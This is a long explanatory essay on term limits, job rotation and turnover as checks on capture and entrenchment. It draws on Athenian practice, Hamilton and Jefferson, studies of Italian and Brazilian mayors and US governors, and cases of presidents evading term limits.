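# Term limits, mandatory rotation and designed turnover as checks on entrenchment

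## Why institutions set an end date on power

Term limits, retirement ages and mandatory rotation set in advance when someone must leave a powerful post, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Constitutions apply these rules to presidents, and other laws and codes apply them to mayors, judges, auditors and inspectors. The old argument for them is that a person who stays in a post for a long time builds up friendships, obligations and dependants, which can bias their judgement or make them very hard to dismiss. The drawback is that the institution loses an experienced person. AI developers now retire old models and replace them with new ones, so the same trade-off may come to matter for AI systems in sensitive roles.

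Rodolfo Pada checked building plans for San Francisco from 1984 to 2017. Builders needed his department's approval to get a permit. According to the Justice Department's *Former San Francisco Department Of Building Inspection Engineer Pleads Guilty*, he admitted taking cash, meals and drinks from executives of a construction planning firm in return for approving their plans and moving them up the queue. He also asked for and received an interest-free loan of $85,000 that one of the executives arranged. The bribes began in 2003, about nineteen years into the job, and continued until he left. Courthouse News' *Former San Francisco building inspector gets one-year sentence in bribery case* puts their total at more than $40,000. His lawyer told the court that he had been "naive and gullible" at the start, while the prosecutor said corruption had become "a way of life". Both may be right. A rule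 that moved plan checkers to other work every few years would at least have made the firm start over with a new checker.

Pada's case is an example of *capture*, in which an official, an auditor or a system comes to serve the interests of the people it ought to be checking. Scholars of regulation use a stricter definition. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* gives one by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School, who say an industry captures its regulator when it deliberately, and consistently or repeatedly, turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. By that definition, a single bought favour is not capture, and neither is a regulator's laziness that merely benefits the industry. "Public interest" is hard to define, but Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that a legislature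 has passed and the courts have upheld.

*Entrenchment* occurs when the advantages of holding power make the holder hard to remove or correct. It can occur without capture, since a popular president may be beholden to nobody and still be impossible to remove. Capture can also occur without entrenchment, since a captured plan checker may be easy to dismiss once someone finds out.

A *fixed term* sets only the date of the next election or appointment. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2010) explain it as a protection for the holder, who can adopt policies that hurt now and help later without being removed whenever opinion shifts. A *term limit* caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold the post. A *retirement age* also limits service, but the length depends on the holder's age at the start. *Rotation* moves holders out at set intervals, often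 into a similar post elsewhere, which keeps their skill in the service while breaking their local ties.

### Athens, Jefferson and Hamilton

In classical Athens, most government posts had short terms that nobody could repeat. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* records that a citizen could hold a civil office only once, except for a seat on the Council, which he could hold twice. Athenians filled the Council's five hundred seats and most routine posts by lot each year. Aristotle also writes that the president of the Council's presiding committee kept the state seal and the treasury keys for a night and a day, and could never serve again. After an official's accounts passed their audit, any citizen had three days to bring a charge against him before an examiner.

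Aristotle's *Politics* lists brief tenure among the marks of democracy, on the principle that citizens should rule and be ruled in turn. In a country larger than a city-state, most people will never hold office under any rules, and Elkins and colleagues observe that the modern case for limits rests instead on preventing tyranny and keeping elections competitive. Athens made exceptions to its limits, allowing a citizen to hold military office any number of times, presumably because losing a good general did more harm than keeping him.

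For most of the Philadelphia convention in 1787, the framers of the American constitution planned for a president with a single seven-year term. Many of them feared that a president hoping for re-election would court Congress. The final text set no limit, which Thomas Jefferson, then the American envoy in Paris, greatly disliked. In a letter to James Madison that December, printed in *Correspondence on a Bill of Rights*, he argued that voters would always re-elect a president if the constitution let them, making him "an officer for life". He predicted that foreign powers would spend money, and even send arms, to have a friend in the post, and that a president who lost narrowly would allege false votes and hold on to the government. He expected voters not to use their power to remove a president every fourth year, just as the Polish Diet could remove its king at any time and never did. Jefferson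 later came to think seven years was too long to be stuck with a bad president and settled on eight with a chance of removal at four, as he explained in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*.

Alexander Hamilton took the other side in March 1788. Writing as Publius, in *The Federalist 72*, he named five ill effects of forcing a president out:

- The holder has less reason to do well, and will not begin long projects that a rival may finish or wreck.
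- The holder has more reason to steal, or to seize power outright, while the chance lasts.
- The country throws away experience at the moment the holder has acquired it.
- In a war or similar crisis it may have barred the very person it needs.
- A change of people brings a change of policy, so administration never settles.

He also pictured former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". His second point was that a greedy official who expects to keep his post will hold back for fear of losing its regular rewards ("His avarice might be a guard upon his avarice"). A fixed exit removes that fear, so the official has less reason to restrain his greed.

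Hamilton and Jefferson disagreed largely about what voters would do. Hamilton trusted them to keep a good president and remove a bad one, while Jefferson thought they would simply keep whoever was in office. Their views on ambitious, popular leaders were closer than they look. Jefferson expected such a man to stay for life if the law allowed it, and Hamilton expected him to turn the public against any law that didn't. Elkins and colleagues recount that Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that under a long-serving ruler the people get used to obeying and the ruler to commanding, but changed his mind after he became the ruler himself.

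### Five effects of an end date

The *tenure effect* is the change in someone's conduct caused by their time in a post. A restaurant inspector who has visited the same kitchens for ten years knows the owners' families and finds it awkward to shut a kitchen down. Longer tenure is also associated with larger losses from workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports a median loss of $50,000 when the culprit had been with the organisation for less than a year and $200,000 when they had been there for more than ten years. Seniority must explain some of that gap, since people tend to be promoted over time, and owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

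Officials also behave differently when they know they cannot be reappointed or re-elected, and this is the *final-term effect*. An employee who has resigned may coast through the last month or copy the client list. A final term can also improve conduct. A president who cannot win a second term has no need to court Congress, and the framers wanted that independence. The final-term effect is easy to confuse with the tenure effect because a mayor in the last permitted term has usually also been in office longer. Studies of mayors in Italy and Brazil have tried to separate the two.

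A newcomer who re-examines a predecessor's work can uncover errors or abuses, which is known as the *fresh-look effect*. For example, a colleague covering for a bookkeeper on holiday might find an invoice from a supplier that does not exist. ACFE found that frauds caused a median loss of $65,000 and lasted a median of eight months in organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays, against $128,000 and twelve months in those with neither. This is only a correlation. Larger organisations were more likely to have each of the eighteen controls in the study, so a firm that rotates its staff probably also has a hotline and an internal audit department. Refusing to take holidays was a warning sign, and the median loss in such cases was $250,000. But compulsory holidays don't end anyone's tenure, and surprise audits were associated with an even larger difference in duration (eight months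 against sixteen), which suggests that an institution can get much of the benefit of a fresh look without replacing anyone.

Each replacement loses some knowledge and continuity, and newcomers make mistakes while they learn. A patient who changes family doctors, for example, may have to answer the same questions and repeat the same blood tests. In government, a new officeholder may also undo good work, since, as Publius complained, successors often treat reversing a predecessor's measures as the best proof of their ability.

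Finally, *carry-over* is the share of a predecessor's ties, habits or dispositions that the successor inherits. If the old manager of a shop trains the new one, the shop will probably go on buying from the old manager's friends. The San Francisco case shows how ties can outlast any one official. Federal prosecutors charged an executive of the planning firm with conspiring to bribe Pada, a second plan checker and a building inspector, according to the Justice Department. A replacement for Pada would therefore have met the same people with the same offers. Leaving the post did not change Pada's conduct either. He went to work for a private consultancy that served small towns, where, Courthouse News reports, he took more than $6,800 in bribes within eighteen months.

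Inspectors sometimes have ties to the industry that are older than the job, and a limit on tenure does little about these, especially if the next inspector comes from the same town. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, federal inspectors of offshore oil platforms accepted meals, shooting contests and a trip to a football game from the companies they inspected. One told an oil company employee that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) found that many of the inspectors and company employees had known one another since childhood. The district manager said that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. The agency sharply reduced the gifts by dismissing a supervisor in January 2007 for accepting one.

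The same investigation found a case of the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there, which he then took. The usual remedy is a *cooling-off period*, a time after leaving office when a person may not work or lobby for those they oversaw.

### How long should a term be?

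Two of these effects pull against each other in a way that simple arithmetic can show. The numbers here are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose that capture costs the public 1 unit in a holder's first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, and that each replacement costs K units. A holder who stays T years then costs 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T+1)/2 in capture, plus K for the changeover. Dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

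K/T + (T+1)/2

With K = 8 the formula gives these values:

| Term in years (T) | Changeover, per year | Capture, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.0 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.5 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.0 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 3.0 | 4.60 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 5.50 |

A four-year term gives the lowest average yearly loss. After three years the average is 4.67, and a fourth year of capture adds only 4, which brings the average down to 4.5. A fifth year adds 5, which raises it again. If the term T need not be a whole number of years, the best term is the square root of 2K, where K is the loss from each changeover, so quadrupling K only doubles the best term. Terms of three or five years would do almost as well as four, but annual terms on the Athenian pattern would double the average loss.

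Any effect that occurs once per holder changes K, the net harm of a replacement. If a newcomer recovers 3.5 units of hidden damage, K falls to 4.5 and the best term to three years. If holders do an extra 4.5 units of harm on their way out, as Hamilton feared, K rises to 12.5 and the best term to five years. The straight-line growth of capture is a guess, and if the damage levels off after the early years, longer terms look better.

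The most important assumption is that each successor starts with none of the old ties, so that the yearly cost of capture drops back to 1 on the day of the handover. The San Francisco and Lake Charles cases give reason to doubt this. If a successor inherits half the old ties, the yearly cost starts well above 1, and the institution incurs the full K while removing only part of the capture. If the successor inherits all of them, the institution still incurs K but removes none of it.

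### What to ask of any such rule

The formula also treats the post as if nobody else had an interest in it. In practice someone chooses the successor and someone can change the date, so five questions apply to every case:

- Does the rule cut the ties that cause the trouble, or do they run through the office, the firm or the town?
- Does it weaken the holder's reasons to do the job well?
- Who gains the power that the departing holder gives up? It might be a party, as with the "rotation in office" of President Andrew Jackson, or it might be permanent staff or the regulated firms.
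- Who picks the successor? The Athenians drew lots, which left nobody to thank.
- Who controls the clock? Michael Bloomberg, as mayor of New York, got the city's charter amended and then won a third term.

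## Mayors in Italy and Brazil

If mayors in their last permitted term run their towns worse than newcomers do, the cause could be their time in office or their inability to run again. The first would be a reason for a shorter limit, and the second a reason for a longer limit or none. Economists have tried to separate the two causes in Italy, where the evidence points mostly to time in office, and in Brazil, where it points mostly to the inability to run again.

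### Building contracts in Italy

Italian towns have to put public works out to tender. A town engineer sets a maximum price, and each firm submits a sealed bid offering a percentage discount on it. Quality does not affect who wins. After a first trimming of the bids, the rules exclude suspiciously large discounts, and the largest remaining discount wins. For example, if bids of 10%, 14% and 16% are left after the trimming, the 16% bid is excluded and the firm that offered 14% gets the work. The mayor chooses a manager from the town's staff to run the auction, pay the firm and monitor the job.

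Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied 28,058 of these auctions in 3,878 towns between 2000 and 2005. On average, 21 firms took part and the winner offered a discount of 12.9%. Voters decide which mayors stay, so comparing new mayors with long-serving ones would not show the effect of time in office. Mayors who favour local firms may get help with their campaigns in return, or voters may find out and remove them.

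Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore looked at elections in which the sitting mayor ran again. When such a mayor wins by a handful of votes, the town gets someone with an extra term behind them, and when the mayor loses by a handful, it gets a newcomer. Bad weather on polling day might decide which. Towns just either side of the line should otherwise be alike, so a sudden difference in their later auctions probably comes from the mayor's time in office. They fitted a curve relating auction results to the mayor's margin of victory or defeat, and measured the jump at zero. One more term had these effects:

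- The number of bidders fell by 11.48%, or about 2.5 firms.
- The winning discount fell by 5.7%, or 0.7 percentage points.
- The share of a term's contracts that went to the most successful firm rose by 25.6%. That share averaged 22%, so the increase is nearly 6 percentage points.

An average project of 540,000 euros cost an estimated 3,426 euros more as a result. That is only 0.6% of the price, but a town pays it on many projects.

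On their own, the close elections are weak evidence. When Coviello and Gagliarducci kept only the closest races and fitted straight lines instead of a curve, the estimated loss of bidders shrank from 2.5 firms to 0.1, and they could not distinguish any of the effects from chance. Some of the imprecision comes from the much smaller sample. The effects of longer tenure are also hard to separate from those of being barred from re-election, because only 24 of the 1,737 re-elected mayors in the sample could run again.

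A change in the law gave Coviello and Gagliarducci a better way to separate the two. In March 1993 Italy limited mayors to two terms, but terms that had already begun did not count. A mayor who first took office in 1992 could win two more terms, while one who first took office in 1994 could win only one more. They compared mayors who started in the five years before the reform with those who started in the four years after it. By 2000–2005 the earlier group had served about one term more. By then, most mayors in both groups had reached their last permitted term, so they had similar prospects and differed mainly in how long they had served.

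In this comparison, an extra term reduced the number of bidders by 16.7% and the winning discount by 9.9%, and raised the top firm's share by about 9 percentage points. The reform also had Italians vote for individual mayoral candidates instead of parties, which may have brought in a different kind of mayor. Mayors who started just after the reform were slightly younger and better educated. But the close-election comparison has unrelated weaknesses, and the two agree on the direction of every effect, so a tenure effect is the most likely explanation.

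Being in a final term had the opposite effect. Among mayors with the same time in office, those who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders, and the most successful firm won a smaller share of the work. Coviello and Gagliarducci suggest that these mayors still had careers to protect, since 46% later won another post in the same town, such as a council seat, and 6% won higher office. In towns with fewer than about 7,000 inhabitants, where a mayor has less chance of moving up, mayors in a final term attracted fewer bidders than other mayors did.

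### Do experienced mayors buy better work?

The same few firms could keep winning contracts at higher prices without any corruption. An experienced mayor may have learned which builders finish on time and use decent concrete, and may steer work to them even if they charge more.

If the higher prices paid under experienced mayors bought better work, their projects should at least finish on time. Coviello and Gagliarducci had delivery dates for 5,218 of the auctions in the close-election sample. Almost 90% of the projects were late, by an average of 178 days, and an extra term in office added about a month to the delay. They also looked at goods such as photocopier paper, where quality hardly varies. Here an extra term cut the discount by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of about 17%. The 1993 comparison gave a similar figure for these goods, but it covered only 1,165 purchases and was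 too imprecise to be strong evidence. Nobody checked how long the roads and schools lasted, so better building could still explain part of their higher price, but quality cannot easily explain the smaller discounts on goods like paper.

Coviello and Gagliarducci had no direct evidence of bribery, but they offered a simple model of how it might grow. A corrupt mayor deals with one firm each term and does not know beforehand whether it will pay a bribe. Suppose three firms in ten would. The chance that the mayor has found one that would pay is then 30% after one term, 51% after two and 66% after three. Under this model, the damage should grow more slowly over time. They tested for this slowdown in the auction data and did not find it.

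The managers who ran the auctions may be part of the explanation. In an average term, one manager handled about 59% of a town's auctions, and an extra term for the mayor raised that share by 11.5 percentage points. New mayors were more likely to appoint a new manager. Some of the benefit of replacing a mayor may therefore come from replacing the manager, which a town could do without waiting for an election.

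Mayors also benefit from experience. In *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024) followed 1,203 Italian municipalities from 1998 to 2015. The term limit applies to mayors but not to their deputies, who often run for mayor when the incumbent has to leave. This allowed a comparison between first-term mayors who had been deputies and those who were beginners. Both have the same reason to please voters, but the former deputies know the work. Former deputies and second-term mayors both spent less than beginners. In an earlier version with data up to 2006, Boetti, Galmarini and colleagues (2023) put the difference in capital spending at about 13%. Among second-term mayors, spending did not clearly differ by whether the deputy was about to stand for election.

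This and the auction result can both be true, because a town can pay more for each project and still spend less in total if it builds less. Coviello and Gagliarducci did find slightly fewer auctions per term under longer-serving mayors. Low spending is therefore a doubtful measure of competence unless we know what the town got for its money.

### Corruption audits in Brazil

Brazilian mayors could not serve two terms in a row until a constitutional amendment in 1997, and the 2000 elections were the first in which sitting mayors could run again. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing the federal money they had received. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each town, going through the accounts, inspecting building works and hearing complaints from residents. In Itapetinga, which had received $110,000 for school lunches, they found that the town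 had posted its calls for bids one hour before the deadline and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had bid in time.

Ferraz and Finan (2009), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, read the reports on 496 towns and added up the money involved in rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated invoices. This money made up 7.4% of the audited funds under second-term mayors. The share was 2 percentage points (27%) lower under first-term mayors, who could run again. After adjusting for differences between towns and between mayors, they estimated the gap at 2.7 points, or about $55,000 for an average town.

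They explain the gap with a model of a corrupt mayor's choice. Suppose the mayor can steal an amount *r* this term. Doing so means losing the next election, while behaving well means winning it and being free to steal later. The mayor holds back if

r ≤ δ(μ + E)

where μ is the amount the mayor can expect to steal next term, E is the value the mayor places on holding office, and δ is a discount for having to wait. In the final term there is no next term to protect, and the mayor takes whatever is available. This is Hamilton's point about the greedy official who expects to keep his post.

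But second-term mayors had also been in office longer, which could explain the 27%. Close elections can't separate the two explanations, because a mayor who narrowly won a second term had both more experience and no further election to face. Ferraz and Finan instead compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had already served as mayor or councillor in earlier years. The gap was still 2.9 points. This rules out simple inexperience, but Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that a mayor who has spent four years out of office may have lost touch with the contractors.

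They also compared second-term mayors with one another. Those who later ran for state or national office in 2006 had misused 4.9 points less of the money than those who did not, although both groups had served equally long. This is consistent with ambition restraining mayors, as it seems to in the larger Italian towns. But mayors whose corruption the auditors had just exposed may have decided not to run, which would produce the same pattern.

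The gap between first-term and second-term mayors also varied with the presence of local media and prosecutors. In towns with no local radio station or newspaper, the share of money misused was almost 10 percentage points higher under second-term mayors. In towns with either one, the difference was only 1.4 points, and it was also small in towns with a public prosecutor. Voters who hear about corruption can deny a mayor a second term, and a prosecutor can bring charges in either term.

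### A second look with 2,197 audits

The 496 reports covered a single mayoral term. The lottery continued until 2015, by which time the reports ran to about 185,000 pages, far too many to code easily by hand. *Reelection Incentives and Corruption* (Dahis, Mattsson and Sales, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4 to extract the amounts and the number of cases from 2,197 audits. The model's figures for the share of corrupt money correlated only moderately with those of human coders (0.44 to 0.47). But the human coders did not agree closely with one another either (0.48 to 0.71), since it is often hard to tell theft from bad bookkeeping.

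Over the whole period, first-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption in their reports, against an average of 77%. This was the only statistically significant difference among the three measures Dahis and colleagues used. The share of money involved, the measure behind the 27% result, was barely lower under first-term mayors, and the new estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original. The study's close-election comparison showed no clear effect on any measure.

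The average covers large changes over time. In the audits of 2003 and 2004, first-term mayors did better than second-term mayors, as Ferraz and Finan had found. The difference almost disappeared from 2005 to 2012, then was large again from 2013 to 2015. Errors by GPT-4 are unlikely to explain why it disappeared, because two datasets coded by other people also show effects near zero from 2005 onwards.

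Dahis and colleagues tested four explanations:

| Possible reason for the change | What they found |
|---|---|
| New mayors in 2000 had to beat sitting mayors, so they may have been unusually good | No support |
| The Workers' Party grew quickly after 2002 and may have chosen candidates carelessly | Some support, but statistically significant only in one hand-coded dataset |
| Prosecution became a stronger deterrent and later a weaker one | Fits the timing |
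| More second-term mayors wanted higher office | No support |

Prosecution is the most convincing of these. Mayors who won in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those who won in 2000, and the risk fell sharply for those who won in 2012. A mayor who fears prison has a reason to behave in any term, so the next election matters less. The small gap that Ferraz and Finan found in towns with prosecutors supports this. Still, four mayoral terms are very little evidence for a pattern, and much else changed in Brazil in those years.

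### American governors

Findings on governors in the United States also reversed. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) found that, between 1950 and 1986, Democratic governors taxed and spent more when they could not run again. When Besley and Case later added data up to the mid-1990s, the difference faded and, as Dahis and colleagues recount, even reversed.

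Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, found a likely reason. In the early decades, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states then moved to two, so a growing share of the governors who could not run again had already been re-elected once. Alt and colleagues studied fourteen states that made this change, using first-term governors who could not run again as a baseline. First-term governors who could run again had the same experience but more reason to work hard, so comparing them with the baseline isolates the effect of accountability. Second-term governors who could not run again had no more reason to work hard than the baseline group, but they had won re-election and learned the job, so comparing them with the baseline isolates the effect of competence.

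| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First term, could run again (accountability) | Second term, could not run again (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Cost of borrowing, in percentage points | 0.06 lower | 0.07 lower |
| Economic growth, in percentage points | 0.66 higher | 0.45 higher (not clearly different from zero) |

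The spending figures show how the old result could disappear. Under a one-term limit, governors who could not run again spent 4.8% more than first-term governors who could. Under a two-term limit, governors who could not run again had experience and had already won re-election, which lowered their spending by 4.1% and left a gap of only 0.7%. The gap shrank because voters had had a chance to remove bad governors and the rest had learned on the job, not because governors had started to work harder in their final term. Alt and colleagues could not separate the two effects, because every experienced governor had also won re-election.

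States did not change their term limits at random, and some may have changed them to keep a popular governor. Excluding governors who were in office when the limits changed barely changed the tax results and strengthened the others. A more basic objection is that Alt and colleagues count low taxes and spending as good performance, which a voter who wants better schools might dispute. The results for borrowing costs do not depend on that judgement.

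### What a limit gains and loses

In Italy, term limits break up relationships between mayors and contractors that make each contract slightly more expensive, and a mayor's final term does little harm except in small towns. But towns lose mayors who know how to run a budget, although they can recover some of that experience by electing a former deputy. The deputy may also keep working with the mayor's contractors, and neither the research on auctions nor the research on spending measured how often that happens.

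In Brazil, a mayor who cannot run again may steal more, particularly where no journalist or prosecutor is watching. The benefit of removing mayors after eight years is unknown because, as Ferraz and Finan point out, the law allows no third consecutive term to compare with the second.

A one-term limit appears to be a poor choice for American governors, since it removes both their incentive to work and the voters' chance to keep someone good. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu reach a similar conclusion in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*. In their model, fitted to governors from 1982 to 2012, two-term limits leave voters 4.2% better off than one-term limits. Even a two-term limit has drawbacks. Alt and colleagues compared second-term governors in states with two-term limits to those in states with no limit, and found taxes about 3% higher and borrowing costs 0.12 percentage points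 higher under the governors who could not run again. But they did not measure favouritism in contracts, which grew with mayors' time in office in Italy, so experienced governors in states with no limit may do harm that these figures miss.

Governments can reduce the harm from a mayor's final term without abandoning term limits. The Brazilian evidence suggests that auditors and prosecutors should be most active in that term, when the mayor has least to fear from voters.

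## Presidents who reach their term limit

An Italian mayor must leave office at the end of a second term because the limit is set in national law, which no mayor can change. A president has a better chance of staying, because the president's party may hold enough seats to amend the constitution and the president may have appointed the judges who interpret it. Since 2000, about a quarter of presidents who reached their term limit have tried to stay in office, and two-thirds of those attempts succeeded.

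These figures come from *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020). They looked at countries that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000 and found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They read news reports and scholarship on the years before each occasion.

The survey counts a formal step, such as a bill to amend the constitution or a court case, as an attempt. It counts a vaguer plan only if the president took concrete steps and the plan caused unrest. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia qualifies, since he bullied his opponents and dropped his bill only the day before it was due in parliament. The survey excludes Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina because she never acted on her supporters' suggestion of a third term, although crowds protested against it. It also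 leaves out anyone whose term had not expired by August 2018, including Xi Jinping, even though China abolished his limit that year.

By these rules there were 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. Sixty out of 234 is 26%, but Versteeg and colleagues write that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and the University of Virginia School of Law repeats this in its summary of the research. The higher figure may exclude presidents who died or resigned before their last term ended, but the paper gives no separate count of them, so a quarter is the safer figure. Excluding the six attempts meant to help a past or future president lowers the share to 23%. Outside the strongest democracies, Versteeg and colleagues estimate that about half tried to stay.

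Not all presidents who left on time did so because of a term limit. George Washington stepped down after two terms when no rule required it, and some presidents who wanted to stay must have seen that they would fail and never tried. Africa offers some evidence that limits help. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) cites a study by the political scientists Daniel Posner and Daniel Young, who found that 70–75% of African leaders who lost power in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s were removed by a coup, an assassination or other force. Between 2000 and 2005, after most of the continent's constitutions had adopted limits, the share was 19%. But competitive elections spread in the same years and may explain much of the drop.

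### Five ways past a limit

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, which is a change from the past. Elkins and colleagues, whose survey reaches back to the nineteenth century, found that 15 of 71 successful overstays involved suspending or disregarding the constitution. Most of today's overstayers first won power in an election and want to look lawful. Violating a term limit is harder to disguise than restricting free speech, because anyone can count the years a president has served.

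| Main route | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 67% | 25 |
| Getting a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Ruling through a chosen replacement | 6 | 10% | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 8% | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 5% | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **100%** | **40** |

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts. Versteeg and colleagues report slightly different shares for amendment, 63% in one place and 66% in another.

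*Amending the constitution* is popular with presidents who reach their limit because it lets them stay in office legally. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let President Paul Kagame run again. Both chambers passed an amendment by more than the required three-quarters, and over 98% of voters approved it in a referendum. The amendment limited future presidents to two five-year terms, but it allowed Kagame another seven-year term before the new limit applied to him, so he could stay until 2034.

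Presidents who tried to abolish their term limit succeeded more often than those who sought one extra term. All sixteen amendments to abolish the limit passed, while eleven of the fifteen that would have added a single term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only very powerful presidents dare to seek abolition. The perfect record for abolition is somewhat misleading, though. Bakili Muluzi of Malawi first sought unlimited terms and lost by three votes in 2002, then sought one extra term and lost again. The survey presumably counts only his second attempt.

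*A new constitution* can restart the count of a president's terms. Bolivia elected Evo Morales president in 2005 and adopted a new constitution in 2009 that allowed two consecutive five-year terms. Morales won again that December. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that his first term did not count because he had served it under the old constitution, and in 2014 he won a third term, which legally counted as his second. Presidents rarely call for a new constitution just to stay in office, since an assembly that can rewrite everything may also take powers away from them.

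The perfect success rate for this route also overstates how often it keeps presidents in office, because it counts Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal as a success. He persuaded the Constitutional Council to let him run in 2012 but lost the election, partly because voters were angry about how he had got onto the ballot.

Morales sought a fourth term through *court reinterpretation*. After he narrowly lost a 2016 referendum on changing the limit, his supporters turned to the constitutional tribunal. Voters elected its judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of a legislature that his party dominated. In 2017 the tribunal struck down the limit. It held that the limit violated the right to take part in politics under international human rights treaties, which rank above the Bolivian constitution. It also held that the drafters had never wanted a limit and had accepted one only as a compromise,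 although they had written it into four separate articles. Courts in Nicaragua and Honduras had already used similar human rights arguments. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has the final say on the treaty these courts relied on, found that indefinite re-election is not a human right. By then Morales had resigned, after a disputed election in 2019 and weeks of protest.

*Delaying elections* requires a believable excuse, usually turmoil in the country. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola was due to leave in 2002, the year a long civil war ended. His government kept postponing the presidential election, saying the country was not ready, and he did not face one until 2012. By then a new constitution had restarted his term count, and he retired in 2017.

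### Why attempts fail

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed. Public resistance stopped twelve, the president's own party stopped two (in Zambia and Nigeria), and a court stopped one.

Many presidents misjudge their chances, even though those who expect to lose have good reason not to try. Versteeg and colleagues explain this with the political scientist Timur Kuran's idea of *preference falsification*. People who fear their government will say they support it, so neither the president nor other citizens know how many are unhappy. A small protest can then grow very quickly as people discover that others agree with them. An attempt to change the term limit gives them an obvious occasion to protest, with a known date and a simple demand that students, churches, unions and rival parties can all support.

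By 2014, President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had been in power for 27 years and seemed to have enough votes in parliament to extend his rule. But some of his allies left to form their own party, tens of thousands of people protested, and a crowd set fire to the parliament building. The army then made him resign.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of a president who tries to overstay should build a broad movement rather than rely on judges. Courts helped the president in about 30% of the successful attempts, which supports the advice against relying on judges. The case for a broad movement is less certain. There were also large protests in Cameroon in 2008 and Burundi in 2015, but security forces killed many protesters and the presidents stayed in office. The survey shows that failed amendments usually met with protest, but it does not compare how often protest succeeds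 with how often it fails.

### Colombia's court in 2010

Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court that stopped a president. The 1991 constitution allowed a single four-year term. In 2004 the party of Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, got Congress to amend it to allow two. The court upheld the amendment, reasoning that voters could still choose someone else and that the bodies that check the president would keep all their powers. Uribe won again in 2006.

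His supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term, and Congress approved it. The court struck it down on 26 February 2010. By seven votes to two, the judges found that Congress had broken the required procedure, a problem that a better-run campaign could have avoided. Their second objection, which passed by only five votes to four, was harder to overcome. They held that Congress and the voters may amend the constitution, but only a specially elected constitutional assembly may replace it. A third term would amount to replacement, because the constitution had set the terms and appointments of other officials on the assumption that presidents would leave sooner. A president who stayed for twelve years could appoint too many of the people who were supposed to check him.

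Some reports put Uribe's approval rating as high as 90%. He could have tried to call an assembly, but he accepted the ruling and left office. His successor, Juan Manuel Santos, also served two terms, and restored the one-term limit during his second.

A court in Niger had made a similar ruling eight months earlier. President Mamadou Tandja wanted a referendum to give him three more years in office, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution did not allow it. Tandja dissolved the court, appointed new judges and held the referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him on 18 February 2010, eight days before the Colombian decision. Uribe did not control the judges in his case and would have faced serious consequences in Colombia for ignoring them, whereas Tandja thought he could defy the court safely. This difference mattered more than the quality of the legal argument.

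### El Salvador and other recent cases

El Salvador's constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, which had just won a large majority in the legislature, dismissed and replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again, and in 2024 he won with about 85% of the vote.

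El Salvador's constitution still contained the term limit. To amend it, one legislature had to approve the change and the next had to ratify it, so that voters had an election in between. In January 2025 Bukele's party completed a change that let a single legislature amend the constitution with a three-quarters vote. On 31 July the party used the new procedure to abolish the limit in one day, by 57 votes to 3, and to lengthen the presidential term from five years to six.

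Three African presidents also got past a limit in 2025. In October, Chad's parliament lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven and removed the cap on the number of terms. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire, who argued that the 2016 constitution had restarted his count, won a fourth term the same month. Togo used a method not among the five in the survey. Its new constitution moved most of the president's powers to a "president of the council of ministers", a post with no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president for twenty years, took that post in May.

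### A third term in the United States

The Twenty-Second Amendment, adopted in 1951 after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections in a row, provides that "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Donald Trump, who won in 2016 and 2024, has reached that limit. Repealing or changing the amendment would require three-quarters of the states to agree, so any thirteen could block it. In January 2025, Republican congressman Andy Ogles proposed a change that would have let Trump run again, but it did not advance.

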